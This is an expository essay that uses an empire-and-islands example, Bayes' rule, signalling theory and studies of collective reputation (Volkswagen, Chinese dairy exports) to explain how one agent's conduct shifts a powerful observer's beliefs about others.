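# How one agent's conduct changes a more powerful agent's beliefs about others

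## The three parties and the ideas needed to follow the argument

When a strong agent deals with a weak one, it learns about that agent and may also learn about others it has not yet met. If a trading company's first supplier in a country is honest, the company may be less cautious with the next. A government may send troops before diplomats to its small neighbours after one of them has cheated it. The weak agent may anticipate this effect and adjust its behaviour, and the strong agent may realise that it has done so. Economists and game theorists study parts of this situation as signalling, trust and reputation, and international relations scholars study it in how great powers deal with small states. Philosophers have asked when one agent's choice is evidence of what others will choose.

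The argument involves three parties. The actor is the weaker agent. The observer is a far more powerful agent that forms beliefs from the actor's conduct and acts on those beliefs. A third party is any other agent about which the observer's beliefs may change as a result.

### An empire, a coastal state and some islands

Suppose a small coastal state has agreed to let an empire's ships take on water in its harbour and to leave their crews and cargo alone. The coastal state is the actor and the empire is the observer. The third parties are several island states offshore that the empire has not yet dealt with. Sooner or later the empire will send ships to one of these islands, and it must decide whether to arm the ships first.

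The empire does not know whether the islanders are trustworthy, meaning that they would receive an unarmed ship honestly. It thinks it equally likely that 80% of the small states in the region are trustworthy and that only 30% are. It therefore gives an unknown island a 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 chance of being trustworthy.

The payoffs to the empire are these:

| | Island is trustworthy | Island is untrustworthy |
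| --- | --- | --- |
| Approach unarmed | +10 | −15 |
| Arm first | 0 | 0 |

At 0.55, an unarmed approach is worth 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 15 = −1.25 on average, which is worse than the 0 from arming. The empire therefore arms, even though it thinks any given island is more likely trustworthy than not, because a bad landing loses 15 and a good one gains only 10. The break-even probability is (S − B)/(G − B), where S is the sure outcome, G the good result of trusting and B the bad one. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) takes this formula from earlier work on trust. Here it gives 15/25, or 0.6, and above that the empire goes unarmed.

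So the empire is five percentage points below the line, and a modest improvement in its opinion of the region would change what it does. The coastal state's conduct could cause that improvement. If the empire's opinion worsened instead, it would keep arming its ships as before.

The empire in the example weighs only payoffs and probabilities, which people don't quite do. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked participants in Boston how probable the good outcome would have to be before they gave up a sure $10 for a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. The break-even probability is about 0.29. When chance settled the outcome, the average answer was 0.37, or 0.32 in a version where the gamble also determined a passive second person's payment. When another person decided whether to reward or betray them, the average rose to 0.54. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed the gap to a dislike of betrayal beyond the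 loss of money. This suggests that a human observer might require a probability well above 0.6.

In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (2011), participants could keep $5 or hand it over for a chance of $10, knowing that the chance of a trustworthy partner was either 46% or 80%. At 46%, slightly worse than break-even, people were more willing to trust a person than to enter a lottery at the same odds. This conflicts with the previous experiment on whether people trust too little or too much. But the difference between 46% and 80% also affected people's choices less when they were trusting than when they were gambling. This is probably the more important caveat here, because an observer who responds weakly to the odds will also respond weakly to an actor who improves them.

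### Bayes' rule and the strength of evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far an observation should change the empire's beliefs, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this the odds ratio rule. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, and it measures the strength of the evidence.

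The encyclopedia illustrates the rule with a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans died that year, so the odds that this person did are roughly 0.0088. Learning that the person was 75 or older raises those odds, because 57% of those who died were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, which brings the odds to about 0.089 and the probability of death to 8.2%. Although the evidence is strong, the person still very probably survived, because death was so improbable to begin with.

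The same rule determines how strong the evidence must be for the empire. Its estimate for an unknown island reaches 0.6 when its confidence in the more favourable hypothesis is also 0.6, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. (The two figures match only because of the numbers in this example.) A probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5, and the empire starts at odds of 1. Any observation more than 1.5 times as probable under the favourable hypothesis as under the other will therefore raise the empire's estimate above 0.6.

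That threshold is low, but it depends on the observer's initial beliefs. A more pessimistic empire, which gave the favourable hypothesis only a 30% chance, would need a likelihood ratio above 3.5 before it left its weapons at home. The two empires could agree on the strength of a piece of evidence and still act differently on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that, in science, people who start with different opinions of a hypothesis can often agree on how well it predicts the data.

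An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 is no evidence at all, which is easy to forget when the observation is welcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, and an observation that every competitor predicts equally well undermines none of them. When the coastal state pays its harbour dues with the imperial fleet anchored outside, the empire gets its money but learns very little about the state's honesty if a dishonest state would also have paid.

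### Disposition, conduct and signals

An agent's conduct is what it does, whatever its reasons. Its disposition is how it would behave if being observed had no consequences for it. In the example, a trustworthy state is one with an honest disposition, but a state with a dishonest disposition may well behave honestly for years.

Rulers have long worried that obedient subjects may not be loyal. In 427 BC the Athenian politician Cleon urged his fellow citizens not to be lenient with Mytilene, a subject city that had revolted. In the text of Thucydides that Hanover College hosts, he tells them that their subjects are "disaffected conspirators" whose obedience owes nothing to Athenian generosity. He may have been wrong about the subjects, but his inference that obedience under threat is poor evidence of loyalty is sound if the disloyal obey nearly as often as the loyal, because the likelihood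 ratio is then close to 1.

Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, a game-theoretic study of the Cold War, that trustworthy states may also enter conflicts, but that an onlooker who sees a conflict should still become more convinced that the states in it are untrustworthy. These claims are compatible because conflict is evidence of untrustworthiness as long as it is more probable among untrustworthy states than among trustworthy ones.

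The empire cares about an island's disposition because it is about to send unarmed ships. When they arrive, the force that normally keeps small states in line is out of sight, so the island's disposition is most likely to show. An island might still behave well for fear of a later punitive expedition, but the example ignores this possibility and treats the chance of an honest reception as the chance that the island is trustworthy.

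In game theory, a signal is an action by which a player can convey something it knows about itself to a player who does not know it. The classic analysis is *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which considers employers who cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. Spence uses "signals" for features an applicant can alter, such as education, and "indices" for those the applicant cannot, such as age. He borrowed both terms from Robert Jervis's work on international relations. For the coastal state, keeping the agreement is a signal in this sense, while its location is an index.

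Spence's main result is that a signal distinguishes good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less. In his numerical example, low-productivity workers are worth 1 to the employer and high-productivity workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group one half. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A low-productivity worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without studying, and so doesn't study. A high-productivity worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and so does study. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is then correct, even though education teaches nobody anything in this model. If education cost both groups one half per unit, both would study and the employer would learn nothing from it.

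By the same reasoning, keeping the agreement distinguishes a trustworthy coastal state from an untrustworthy one only if keeping it is harder for the untrustworthy state, for instance because that state gives up plunder that the trustworthy one never wanted. An action can carry information even if the agent doesn't mean it to. Spence adds that an applicant who acquires an education "need not think of himself as signaling".

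### What "far more powerful" means

Here "far more powerful" means that the observer can easily impose its will on the actor. The actor cannot deter the observer by threatening harm, and it has little to offer that the observer could not take. The actor can therefore influence the observer mainly through what the observer learns from it.

In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume describes an extreme case in which rational creatures live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance" and could never make anyone feel their resentment. He concludes that humans would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, since justice exists because it is useful to both sides, and that their only protection would be human compassion. Whether or not he is right about justice, the creatures have no bargaining power in the ordinary sense.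 Besides information, only human kindness could affect how humans treat them. The running example excludes kindness by making the empire's payoffs depend only on how its own ships fare.

Real disparities in power are less extreme than Hume's. In 416 BC Athens sent an expedition to Melos, a small island that had refused to join its empire. In Thucydides' account, which Fordham University hosts in translation, the Athenian envoys decline to discuss right and wrong because "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians refused to submit. They twice captured part of the siege lines, and Athens had to send reinforcements before the town surrendered. The Athenians then killed the adult men and sold the women and children into slavery. The Melians' resistance did Athens some harm, though little relative to its resources. The phrase "far more powerful" covers disparities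 like this one as well as Hume's.

The Athenians told the Melians that accepting Melian neutrality would harm Athens more than Melian hostility would, because Athens' subjects would take it as proof of weakness. In that case bystanders infer something about the strong party, whereas the running example is about what the strong party infers about the bystanders.

### Three questions

The empire watches the coastal state and then has to decide about an island. Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014), in *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust*, analyse a similar but easier three-party case. Two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller and can pay to share what they know of his conduct, so each buyer hears about the person she is going to trust. The empire has no reports about the islands themselves, so it needs some reason to think that islands and coastal states are alike, and it might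 think they differ. The Athenians told the Melians that mainland peoples gave them little alarm and that islanders were more likely to do something rash. An observer with that opinion might learn a great deal from Melos about other islands and hardly anything from a coastal state.

The coastal state may keep its agreement in order to improve the empire's view of the islands, and the empire may know it. That intention alone does not make the conduct worthless as evidence, since lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management present signalling as something that players with private information do to distinguish themselves from others. On Spence's account, the test is whether untrustworthy states would find the same conduct too burdensome to copy, but being watched gives them a new reason to accept the burden.

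The actor must also decide whether to cooperate with the observer or prepare for conflict with it. Cooperation may leave the coastal state exposed if the empire turns on it, and the islands may get much of the benefit. The decision also depends on whether the actor should judge an act only by what it would bring about, as causal decision theory holds, or also by what it indicates about the world, as evidential decision theory holds.

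## When one agent's conduct is evidence about another

The empire can learn about the islands from the coastal state's conduct because it is unsure whether 80% or 30% of the region's small states are trustworthy, and every state it deals with is a sample from that population. The value of one sample is easiest to work out if conduct is sincere, meaning that trustworthy states always keep the agreement and untrustworthy ones always break it. A later section deals with untrustworthy states that behave well only because the empire is watching.

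### The calculation with sincere conduct

Suppose the coastal state keeps the agreement. The probability of that was 0.8 if most states in the region are trustworthy and 0.3 if few are, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. The empire's odds that most are trustworthy rise from 1 to 2.67, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 2.67/3.67 = 0.727. Its new estimate of the probability that an unknown island would keep an agreement is therefore 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664.

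If the coastal state breaks the agreement instead, the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7. The likelihood ratio is 0.286, so the odds fall to 0.286 and confidence in the favourable hypothesis drops to 0.286/1.286 = 0.222. The estimate for an island is then 0.222 × 0.8 + 0.778 × 0.3 = 0.411.

| | Before any conduct | Agreement kept | Agreement broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that 80% are trustworthy | 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.222 |
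| Estimate for an unknown island | 0.55 | 0.664 | 0.411 |
| Average payoff of an unarmed approach | −1.25 | about +1.6 | about −4.7 |
| What the empire does | arms | goes unarmed | arms |

A breach moves the estimate more (down by 0.139) than good conduct does (up by 0.114), because the empire thought good conduct slightly more likely and so finds a breach more surprising. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out (0.55 × 0.664 + 0.45 × 0.411 = 0.55), so the empire cannot expect watching the coastal state to improve its opinion of the islands. Watching should still lead to a better decision, since in one of the two cases the empire will stop arming.

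The coastal state's conduct is evidence about other states only because the empire is unsure what share of the region's states are trustworthy. If the empire were certain that the share was exactly 55%, it would give an unknown island a 0.55 probability of being trustworthy. Watching the coastal state keep its word for years would tell the empire something about that state, but its estimate for the island would stay at 0.55.

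### How prior knowledge shrinks the effect

That doubt shrinks as the empire deals with more states. Suppose it has already dealt with ten other small states in the region, and eight kept their word while two broke it. Each state that kept its word multiplies the odds that most states are trustworthy by 2.67, and each breach multiplies them by 0.286, which brings the odds to about 209 to 1. The empire is now 99.5% confident that most states are trustworthy, and it puts the probability that an unknown island will keep its word at 0.798.

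If the coastal state now breaks the agreement, the odds fall to about 60. That is still a confidence of 98.4%, and the estimate for an island only falls from 0.798 to 0.792. The breach has the same likelihood ratio as before, but it lowers the estimate by little more than half a percentage point, compared with fourteen points previously. Good conduct would have changed the estimate even less, raising it to 0.799. This empire's estimate would fall back below 0.6 only after four breaches in a row.

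Part of that stability comes from allowing only two possible shares, since ten results nearly settle which is right. Suppose instead that an empire starts by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Its estimate after *k* honest states out of *n* is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. After eight out of ten, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75, and one more breach lowers it to 9/13, or 0.692. That drop of nearly six points is about ten times as large as in the two-hypothesis case, but much smaller than the seventeen points by which a breach would have lowered the estimate at the start. Experience therefore reduces the effect of a breach in both cases, but the size of the reduction depends on how many possible shares the observer considers. An empire that suspected the region had changed since its earlier dealings would also give its old records less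 weight.

The coastal state therefore has the most influence if it is among the first small states the empire meets. The hundredth would have almost none, however it behaved.

### The linear version

A short formula gives the same results. Let *r* be the correlation between the qualities of the two agents. It is 0 when the quality of one is no guide to the quality of the other and 1 when the two always match. If the observer thinks the two agents' qualities vary by the same amount, then

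change in the estimate of the third party = *r* × change in the estimate of the actor.

In the example, *r* is the variance of the unknown share divided by the variance of a single state's trustworthiness. Both possible shares lie 0.25 from their average, so the variance of the share is 0.25², or 0.0625. The variance of a single state's trustworthiness is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475, so *r* is about 0.253. When the coastal state sincerely keeps the agreement, the estimate of its trustworthiness rises by 0.45, from 0.55 to 1, and the estimate for another state rises by 0.253 × 0.45, which is the 0.114 found above. When it breaks the agreement, the estimate of its trustworthiness falls by 0.55, and the estimate for another state falls by 0.253 × 0.55, or 0.139. For the empire that has already dealt with ten states, *r* is only about 0.007.

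The formula is exact for yes-or-no qualities, as trustworthiness is here, and for qualities that follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve). In other cases it is the best straight-line approximation. If the third party's quality varies more than the actor's, the change in belief about the third party grows in proportion to the ratio of the third party's standard deviation to the actor's.

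When the empire's estimate of the coastal state's trustworthiness rises, its estimate for each island rises by 0.253 times as much. This ratio is most useful when the evidence about the actor is itself uncertain. The estimate for an island has to rise by 0.05 to reach the empire's threshold of 0.6, so the estimate for the coastal state has to rise by 0.05/0.253, or about 0.2. The empire would therefore go unarmed to the islands once it was about 75% sure that the coastal state was trustworthy. Complete certainty about the coastal state would raise the estimate for an island only to 0.664 by this route.

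### What the actor knows about the third party

So far the empire has learned about the islands only from the coastal state's own disposition. But the coastal state has long been the islands' neighbor and probably knows some of them well. If it treats a particular island as a friend or a threat, the empire can infer part of what the coastal state knows about that island.

Suppose the coastal state leaves its fishing boats unguarded near 90% of the islands it knows to be trustworthy and near 20% of the others. Unguarded boats then have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raise the empire's estimate that the island is trustworthy from 0.55 to 0.846. Guarded boats have a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, and lower the estimate to 0.133. Both changes are much larger than any the harbour agreement could justify, because they rest on information about this particular island. They would occur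 even if the empire knew the exact share of trustworthy states in the region.

The linear formula does not cover this case, since it assumes that the evidence bears on the third party only through the actor's quality. Here the actor's quality hardly matters, because a state that steals may still know very well which neighbours would steal from it.

The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. A coastal state might honour its agreement with the empire, which raises the empire's estimate for islands in general to 0.664, while posting guards against one of those islands. If the guards are as informative as before, the empire's estimate for that island falls to about 0.20. The more the empire respects the coastal state's judgement, the further the estimate falls.

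How much the empire should infer depends on what other reasons the coastal state might have for its precautions. If pirates work the same waters, the state would guard its boats near honest and dishonest islands alike, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The state may also have built its seaward forts in response to the empire's own fleet. If the empire overlooked this possibility, it could mistake the state's fear of the empire for a warning about the islands.

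### Ties between the actor and the third party

Two agents can also behave alike because something connects them. They may have the same ruler, rely on the same supplier or take the same ally's advice. The actor's conduct may then be direct evidence of what will determine the third party's conduct.

Suppose the empire thinks there is a 30% chance that the council governing the coastal state also governs a certain island. If the council governs both, they certainly share a disposition. If not, the island is an ordinary member of the region. The estimate for the island becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.664 = 0.765 when the coastal state keeps the agreement, and 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.411 = 0.288 when it breaks the agreement. The possible tie raises *r* from 0.253 to 0.477. The tie helps the island if the coastal state keeps the agreement and hurts it otherwise, so an island unsure of its neighbour might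 prefer the empire to think them unconnected.

Ties can also produce a negative correlation. Suppose a faction friendly to the empire and a hostile one fought a civil war in the region, and the losers fled to the islands. The better the coastal state treats the empire's ships, the more likely it is that the friendly faction won the mainland and the hostile one is on the islands. With *r* at −0.2, sincere good conduct by the coastal state would lower the estimate for the islands from 0.55 to 0.46.

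### When the observer sees an exception

If the observer regards an actor as a special case, *r* is 0, and the actor's conduct doesn't change the observer's beliefs about others. The empire might attribute the coastal state's honesty to a queen who grew up in the imperial capital, or it might share the Athenian opinion that mainlanders and islanders are different sorts of people. Either way, it can think very highly of the coastal state and still arm every ship it sends to the islands.

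An observer that merely suspects an exception can treat good and bad conduct quite differently. Suppose the empire thinks the coastal state is equally likely to be an ordinary member of the region or an exception. An ordinary state keeps the agreement with probability 0.55, and an exception of this kind always keeps it. Keeping the agreement is therefore evidence that the coastal state is an exception, and it lowers the chance that the state is ordinary from 0.5 to 0.355. The new estimate for an island is 0.355 × 0.664 + 0.645 × 0.55 = 0.590, just short of the threshold, so the empire keeps arming. But if the coastal state breaks the agreement, it cannot be an exception, and the estimate for the islands falls to 0.411.

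The empire in this version reasons correctly, and the probabilities still average to 0.55, but good conduct no longer changes its decision, while bad conduct still has its full effect. An observer should similarly discount good conduct if it chose the actor because the actor looked safe. If the empire picked this harbour from dozens because of its good reputation, an honest reception there was likely even in a region full of thieves.

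### When good results by one agent make another look worse

The islands in the example are unknown to the empire. The inference changes if the empire already has a result from an island and is trying to interpret it.

Suppose both the coastal state and an island owe the empire grain. An honest state delivers in full after a good harvest and falls short after a bad one. A dishonest state always falls short and blames the weather. The whole region has either a good harvest or a bad one, with equal probability, and the empire cannot observe which. Assume the empire already knows that 55% of states are honest, so that the earlier effect plays no part.

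When the island falls short, the empire lowers its estimate that the island is honest from 0.55 to 0.379, because an honest island falls short with probability 0.5 and a dishonest one with probability 1. Then the coastal state delivers in full. The harvest must have been good, so the island has no excuse and the estimate falls to zero. If the coastal state had also fallen short, the island's excuse would have become more believable and the estimate would have risen to 0.457.

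When agents differ in quality and also share circumstances, the two effects compete. Suppose each agent's result is the sum of its quality, a circumstance common to both and its own luck, all normally distributed. Write *C* for the variance of the common circumstance and *L* for the variance of each agent's luck. For a given result by the third party, a better result by the actor raises the observer's estimate of the third party if

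*r* × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *C*

and lowers it if the inequality goes the other way. With *r* at 0.253, as in the main example, luck has to vary about three times as much as the common circumstance before the actor's success is good news for the third party. That is a demanding condition. Neighbours in the same climate and the same markets may often fail it.

The condition applies only where the observer has a result from both agents. If the empire has never dealt with the island, it has no earlier result to reinterpret. A shared circumstance then weakens the evidence, since the coastal state's good result may just reflect a good year, but cannot reverse the direction of that evidence.

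Employers and regulators make comparisons of this kind when they judge a manager or a firm against others facing the same conditions. If a manager's pay depends on doing better than a rival, a recession that hits them both does not reduce it. In *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives*, Meyer and Vickers (1997) start from the well-known result that such comparisons can improve explicit contracts by giving a better trade-off between insurance and incentives. They then consider agents who also care about what the observer will infer for the future. Managers think of their careers, and regulated firms may hold back because good results now would bring tougher targets later (the "ratchet effect"). Meyer and Vickers show that in these settings the effect of comparison on incentives can either reinforce the insurance benefit or work against it. A small state may therefore have either more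 or less reason to perform well when the empire can also see its neighbours' results.

### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In economics, a collective reputation is what an observer believes about a group's members in general and uses to judge members it does not know. The next section covers Jean Tirole's theory of how groups acquire one. There is also field evidence, mostly from scandals, that observers judge one agent by another's conduct.

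In 2015 regulators revealed that Volkswagen had equipped diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) used the scandal as a natural experiment to test whether it hurt other German carmakers, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group's sales after an event with the change in a comparison group's sales over the same period, to remove the effect of market-wide changes. They also used demand estimation, a statistical model of how buyers choose among cars, to express any loss of appeal in money.

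They found that consumers valued the other German manufacturers' vehicles at $2,057 less on average, and that these manufacturers' annual sales fell by 34.6%. Another German car was an obvious replacement for buyers who had given up on a Volkswagen, so the damage to the other firms' reputation must have outweighed whatever business they gained from those buyers.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret as a change in belief. Some buyers who left Volkswagen presumably went to carmakers outside Germany, and if those carmakers serve as the comparison group, their extra sales widen the measured gap. A model of demand can account for this switching, which is a good reason to use both methods. Buyers may also have turned away from German cars for different reasons. Some may have suspected the other firms of cheating too, which is the inference from conduct to disposition that matters here.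 Others may have lost interest in diesel engines or found the idea of a German car less appealing.

### Chinese dairy exporters

The second case is the contamination of Chinese milk and infant formula with melamine, an industrial chemical, in 2008. By December of that year, four infants had died and hospitals had admitted 51,900 children. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) combined official inspection reports with administrative records of each firm's exports to distinguish firms that inspectors had found selling contaminated products from those they had cleared and those they had not inspected.

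The contaminated firms' export revenue fell by 84% relative to the national industrial trend. The spillover onto uncontaminated firms was 64% as large, which implies a fall of about 54%. Import bans do not appear to fully explain the spillover, because it remains after excluding the countries that imposed them.

The 64% figure shows that the transfer was large in commercial terms. It would also estimate *r*, how similar buyers thought the firms were, if exports moved in proportion to buyers' beliefs, but they probably didn't. A buyer with other suppliers may stop ordering once the risk passes some level, much as the empire's decision flips at 0.6, so two quite different degrees of suspicion can lead to the same lost order.

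The differences between markets and firms fit the earlier calculations rather well. Bai and colleagues found smaller spillovers in destinations where people were better informed about which firms were involved in the scandal. Chinese news reports usually printed the full list of contaminated firms and foreign ones usually did not, so many buyers abroad could judge a firm by little except its country of origin. New firms suffered more than established ones, as one would expect if buyers judge a firm by its group when it has no record of its own. The structure of the supply chain also mattered, especially where production was split among many separate businesses. A plausible explanation is that foreign buyers could not tell whose milk had gone into a given firm's powder, which is a case of evidence transferring through ties. In the version published in 2022, Bai and colleagues again examine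 how information accuracy, the observability of the supply chain and prior export experience affect the strength of the spillover.

More discouragingly, firms cleared by government inspectors did no better than firms that had not been inspected. Perhaps foreign buyers never learned which firms had passed, or perhaps the scandal had damaged their trust in the inspectors as well as the milk. One round of inspections also covered only 8 of the 204 exporters in the comparison, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. Still, the finding gives an island little reason to expect that a certificate of good character would undo the harm of a neighbour's breach.

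### From buyers to a single powerful observer

Both studies are about bad conduct, so their results don't directly predict the benefits of good conduct. In the linear formula with sincere conduct, if *p* is the observer's initial estimate of each agent, a breach lowers the estimate of the third party by *r* × *p* and good conduct raises it by *r* × (1 − *p*). At the empire's initial estimate of 0.55, the two changes are nearly equal. But buyers of cars and milk powder presumably think at first that most producers are honest. If their initial estimate is 0.9, a breach moves it nine times as far as good conduct does. The coastal state's good conduct has more room to improve beliefs about others than an honest dairy's does, because the empire starts with a lower opinion of the region.

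The observers in these studies also differ from the empire because they are many buyers rather than a single dominant power. Each buyer makes a small decision and the studies measure the total, so sales can fall by a third even if two thirds of buyers have not changed their minds. The empire has one opinion and one policy, so it sends the islands either an armed fleet or an unarmed one. A buyer who has doubts can also easily switch suppliers and never find out whether the doubts were justified. The empire will have to deal with the islands sooner or later, and unlike a buyer, it can send inspectors, demand hostages or conquer them.

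## Who gains from the changed belief and who pays for it

When the coastal state keeps its agreement, it gives up whatever it could have taken from the empire's ships. Much of the benefit goes to the islands, which may now meet unarmed ships instead of a war fleet. Whether the coastal state has a reason to accept this loss depends on how much the empire's opinion of the islands matters to it.

### Why an actor would care

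The actor may simply value the third parties. People in the coastal state might have relatives on the islands, or wish the islanders well. People also seem willing to pay for their group's reputation even when nobody can trace their conduct to them. In an experiment reported in *Group Image Concerns* (Apffelstaedt, Doğan and Hoffmann, 2024), students at two German universities gave charity an average of €88.16 out of €200 when their donation stayed private, and €101.02 when it became public as their university's donation. The donors' names stayed secret in both cases, so they weren't protecting their own reputations. Participants also gave up an average of €5.65 out of €50 to keep another student's donation of zero from becoming public. They may have been thinking of their fellow students, or may just have disliked belonging to a group that looked mean.

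An actor also has a selfish reason to care about the group's reputation if it expects the observer to judge it as a member. Suppose the empire's new governor has lost the old records and knows only that the region's small states are generally reliable. The coastal state then benefits from the region's good name. This motive requires the observer to know something about individual conduct, but not everything. Tirole (1993) points out in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* that a group's reputation would play no role if outsiders could see exactly what each member had done, and that no member would have an incentive to maintain it if outsiders could see nothing.

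The observer's treatment of the actor may also depend on what it expects of the third parties. The empire might keep a garrison in the coastal state's harbour for as long as it expects trouble from the islands. Tirole's model of extortion works in a similar way. An official who expects firms to offer bribes in future has a reason to refuse service to a firm that offers none today, because helping it might show later firms that he is soft. If he expects no bribes from anyone, he gains nothing by refusing and does his job. How he treats one firm therefore depends on what he expects of firms he has yet to meet. (A later section considers third parties that are stronger than the observer itself.)

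But the actor may gain when others look bad. An empire that distrusts the islands might pay the coastal state well for a friendly harbour nearby. The coastal state would then have a reason to discredit the islands, for instance by posting guards against them even though it knows they are honest. This can backfire if the empire thinks the coastal state and the islands are alike, because it may then distrust both, much as Volkswagen's scandal hurt the other German carmakers that Bachmann and colleagues studied.

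The coastal state could also try to get the empire to stop treating it as an example of the region. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) describes a model by Kaifu Zhang in which makers of high-quality goods have an incentive to dissociate themselves from their country's label, because other firms free-ride on their efforts. Their departure reduces the free-riding and can even improve the group's reputation. But the islands would lose the benefit of the coastal state's good conduct.

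### The free-rider problem

Suppose that by keeping the agreement, the coastal state loses 3 and gains 1, while the islands gain 8. The total gain is 1 + 8 − 3 = 6, but the coastal state loses 2 overall, so it breaks the agreement if it cares only about its own payoff. It would keep the agreement willingly only if it valued a gain to the islands at more than a quarter as much as an equal gain of its own, since 0.25 × 8 = 2.

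The problem remains when everyone is in the same position. For example, nine states could each make an effort to improve their region's reputation. Each effort would lower the payoff of the state making it by 3 and raise every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. If all nine make the effort, each ends up with 9 − 3 = 6. A state that holds back while the other eight go ahead gets 8. Each state is better off by 2 if it holds back, whatever the others do, but if they all hold back, they all get 0.

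The islands could pay the coastal state to behave well. Any payment between 2 and 8 would leave both sides better off. The islands would have to know the empire was coming, be able to check the coastal state's conduct, and convince it that they would pay. They would also have to split the payment among themselves, and each island would prefer that the others pay. In a model by Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, groups of producers with a shared reputation break up without such transfers, even when staying together would be efficient, but simple contracts among members prevent this. The contracts in Fleckinger (2024) are also budget-balanced, so the group needs no outside money.

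A penalty of more than 2 would also work, if somebody in the group can detect a breach and is willing to punish it. Tirole gives the example of a firm whose customers cannot tell which worker made a faulty product. The firm may find out and dismiss the worker, but this threat is weaker in a firm with a poor reputation, where low prices make the job less worth keeping. Kimbrough and Rubin (2015), in *Sustaining Group Reputation*, tested punishment within groups in a laboratory trust game in which players knew only which group their partner belonged to. The threat of punishment alone discouraged bad behaviour, and their 2013 working paper adds that it did so even when players rarely carried it out. The islands could close their markets to the coastal state, but they probably have less power over it than those groups had over their members.

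Repeated dealings can replace formal payments and penalties. Suppose the nine states face the same choice again and again, and all stop making the effort once any of them has held back. Holding back then gains a state 2 points once and costs it 6 in every later round. Cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one quarter, because at one quarter the expected total from cooperating is 6/(1 − 0.25) = 8, which equals the 6 + 2 a state gets by holding back. The states must also be able to observe one another and must expect the empire's opinion to remain worth influencing. It may not remain so, because each new observation tends to change an experienced observer's beliefs less. Once an effort is worth less than a third of a point to each state, the combined benefit to all nine is below the cost of 3 and they have no reason to continue.

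### How a group gets stuck with a bad reputation

In these examples the reward for good conduct is fixed, but in Tirole's 1996 model it depends on the group's reputation. Each period a buyer meets a new supplier and offers it either a valuable job that requires trust or a safer, less valuable one. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists, who cheat when they gain from it.

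The buyer often fails to discover that a supplier has cheated before, and doesn't know how long the supplier has been in business. A clean record could belong to an honest supplier, a newcomer or a cheat who hasn't been caught, so the buyer has to judge the supplier partly by how suppliers in general have behaved.

Tirole's argument is easier to follow with illustrative numbers in place of his symbols. Suppose 30% of suppliers are honest, 20% are dishonest and 50% are opportunists. One in ten leaves each period, and a newcomer takes its place. A buyer who meets a supplier that has cheated before has a 40% chance of finding out. Like the empire, buyers need a 0.6 chance of honest treatment before they trust anyone.

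If opportunists behave honestly, 80% of suppliers are honest. Dishonest suppliers appear to have clean records 64% of the time, counting newcomers who have not yet cheated. A supplier with a clean record will therefore serve honestly with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64) = 0.86, so buyers offer it the valuable job. If opportunists cheat, only 30% of suppliers are honest, the probability is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64) = 0.40, and buyers offer everyone the safe job.

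Suppose the valuable job is worth 10 more to a supplier than the safe one, cheating gains 2.5 each time, and a payoff in the next period is worth 0.7 of the same payoff now. In this version of the model, repeated cheating is no more likely to be discovered than a single act, so an opportunist who has cheated once may as well continue. The discounted gain from cheating every period is 2.5/0.3, or about 8.3. When buyers are trusting, the cheat also has a 40% chance of losing the valuable job in every later period, a discounted expected loss of about 9.3, so honesty is the better choice. When buyers trust nobody, exposure does the opportunist no harm and honesty brings no reward, so he cheats, and the buyers' belief is self-fulfilling in both cases.

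A temporary shock can move the group from the good outcome to the bad one. Suppose cheating becomes so profitable for one period that every opportunist cheats, and conditions then return to normal. These opportunists have already damaged their records and will keep cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but buyers cannot distinguish them from the older suppliers. Even if all new opportunists were honest, a supplier with a clean record would serve honestly with probability 0.47 one period after the shock and 0.59 after four. Buyers would start trusting again only in the fifth period.

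A newcomer in the first period after the shock therefore has to wait at least four periods before honesty can earn it a valuable job. Because of that delay, it gains 8.3 by cheating and loses at most 3.2 in future trust, so it cheats. Newcomers in the next period face the same choice, and their predecessors have been no more honest than before. The bad reputation can then outlast everyone who was present for the shock.

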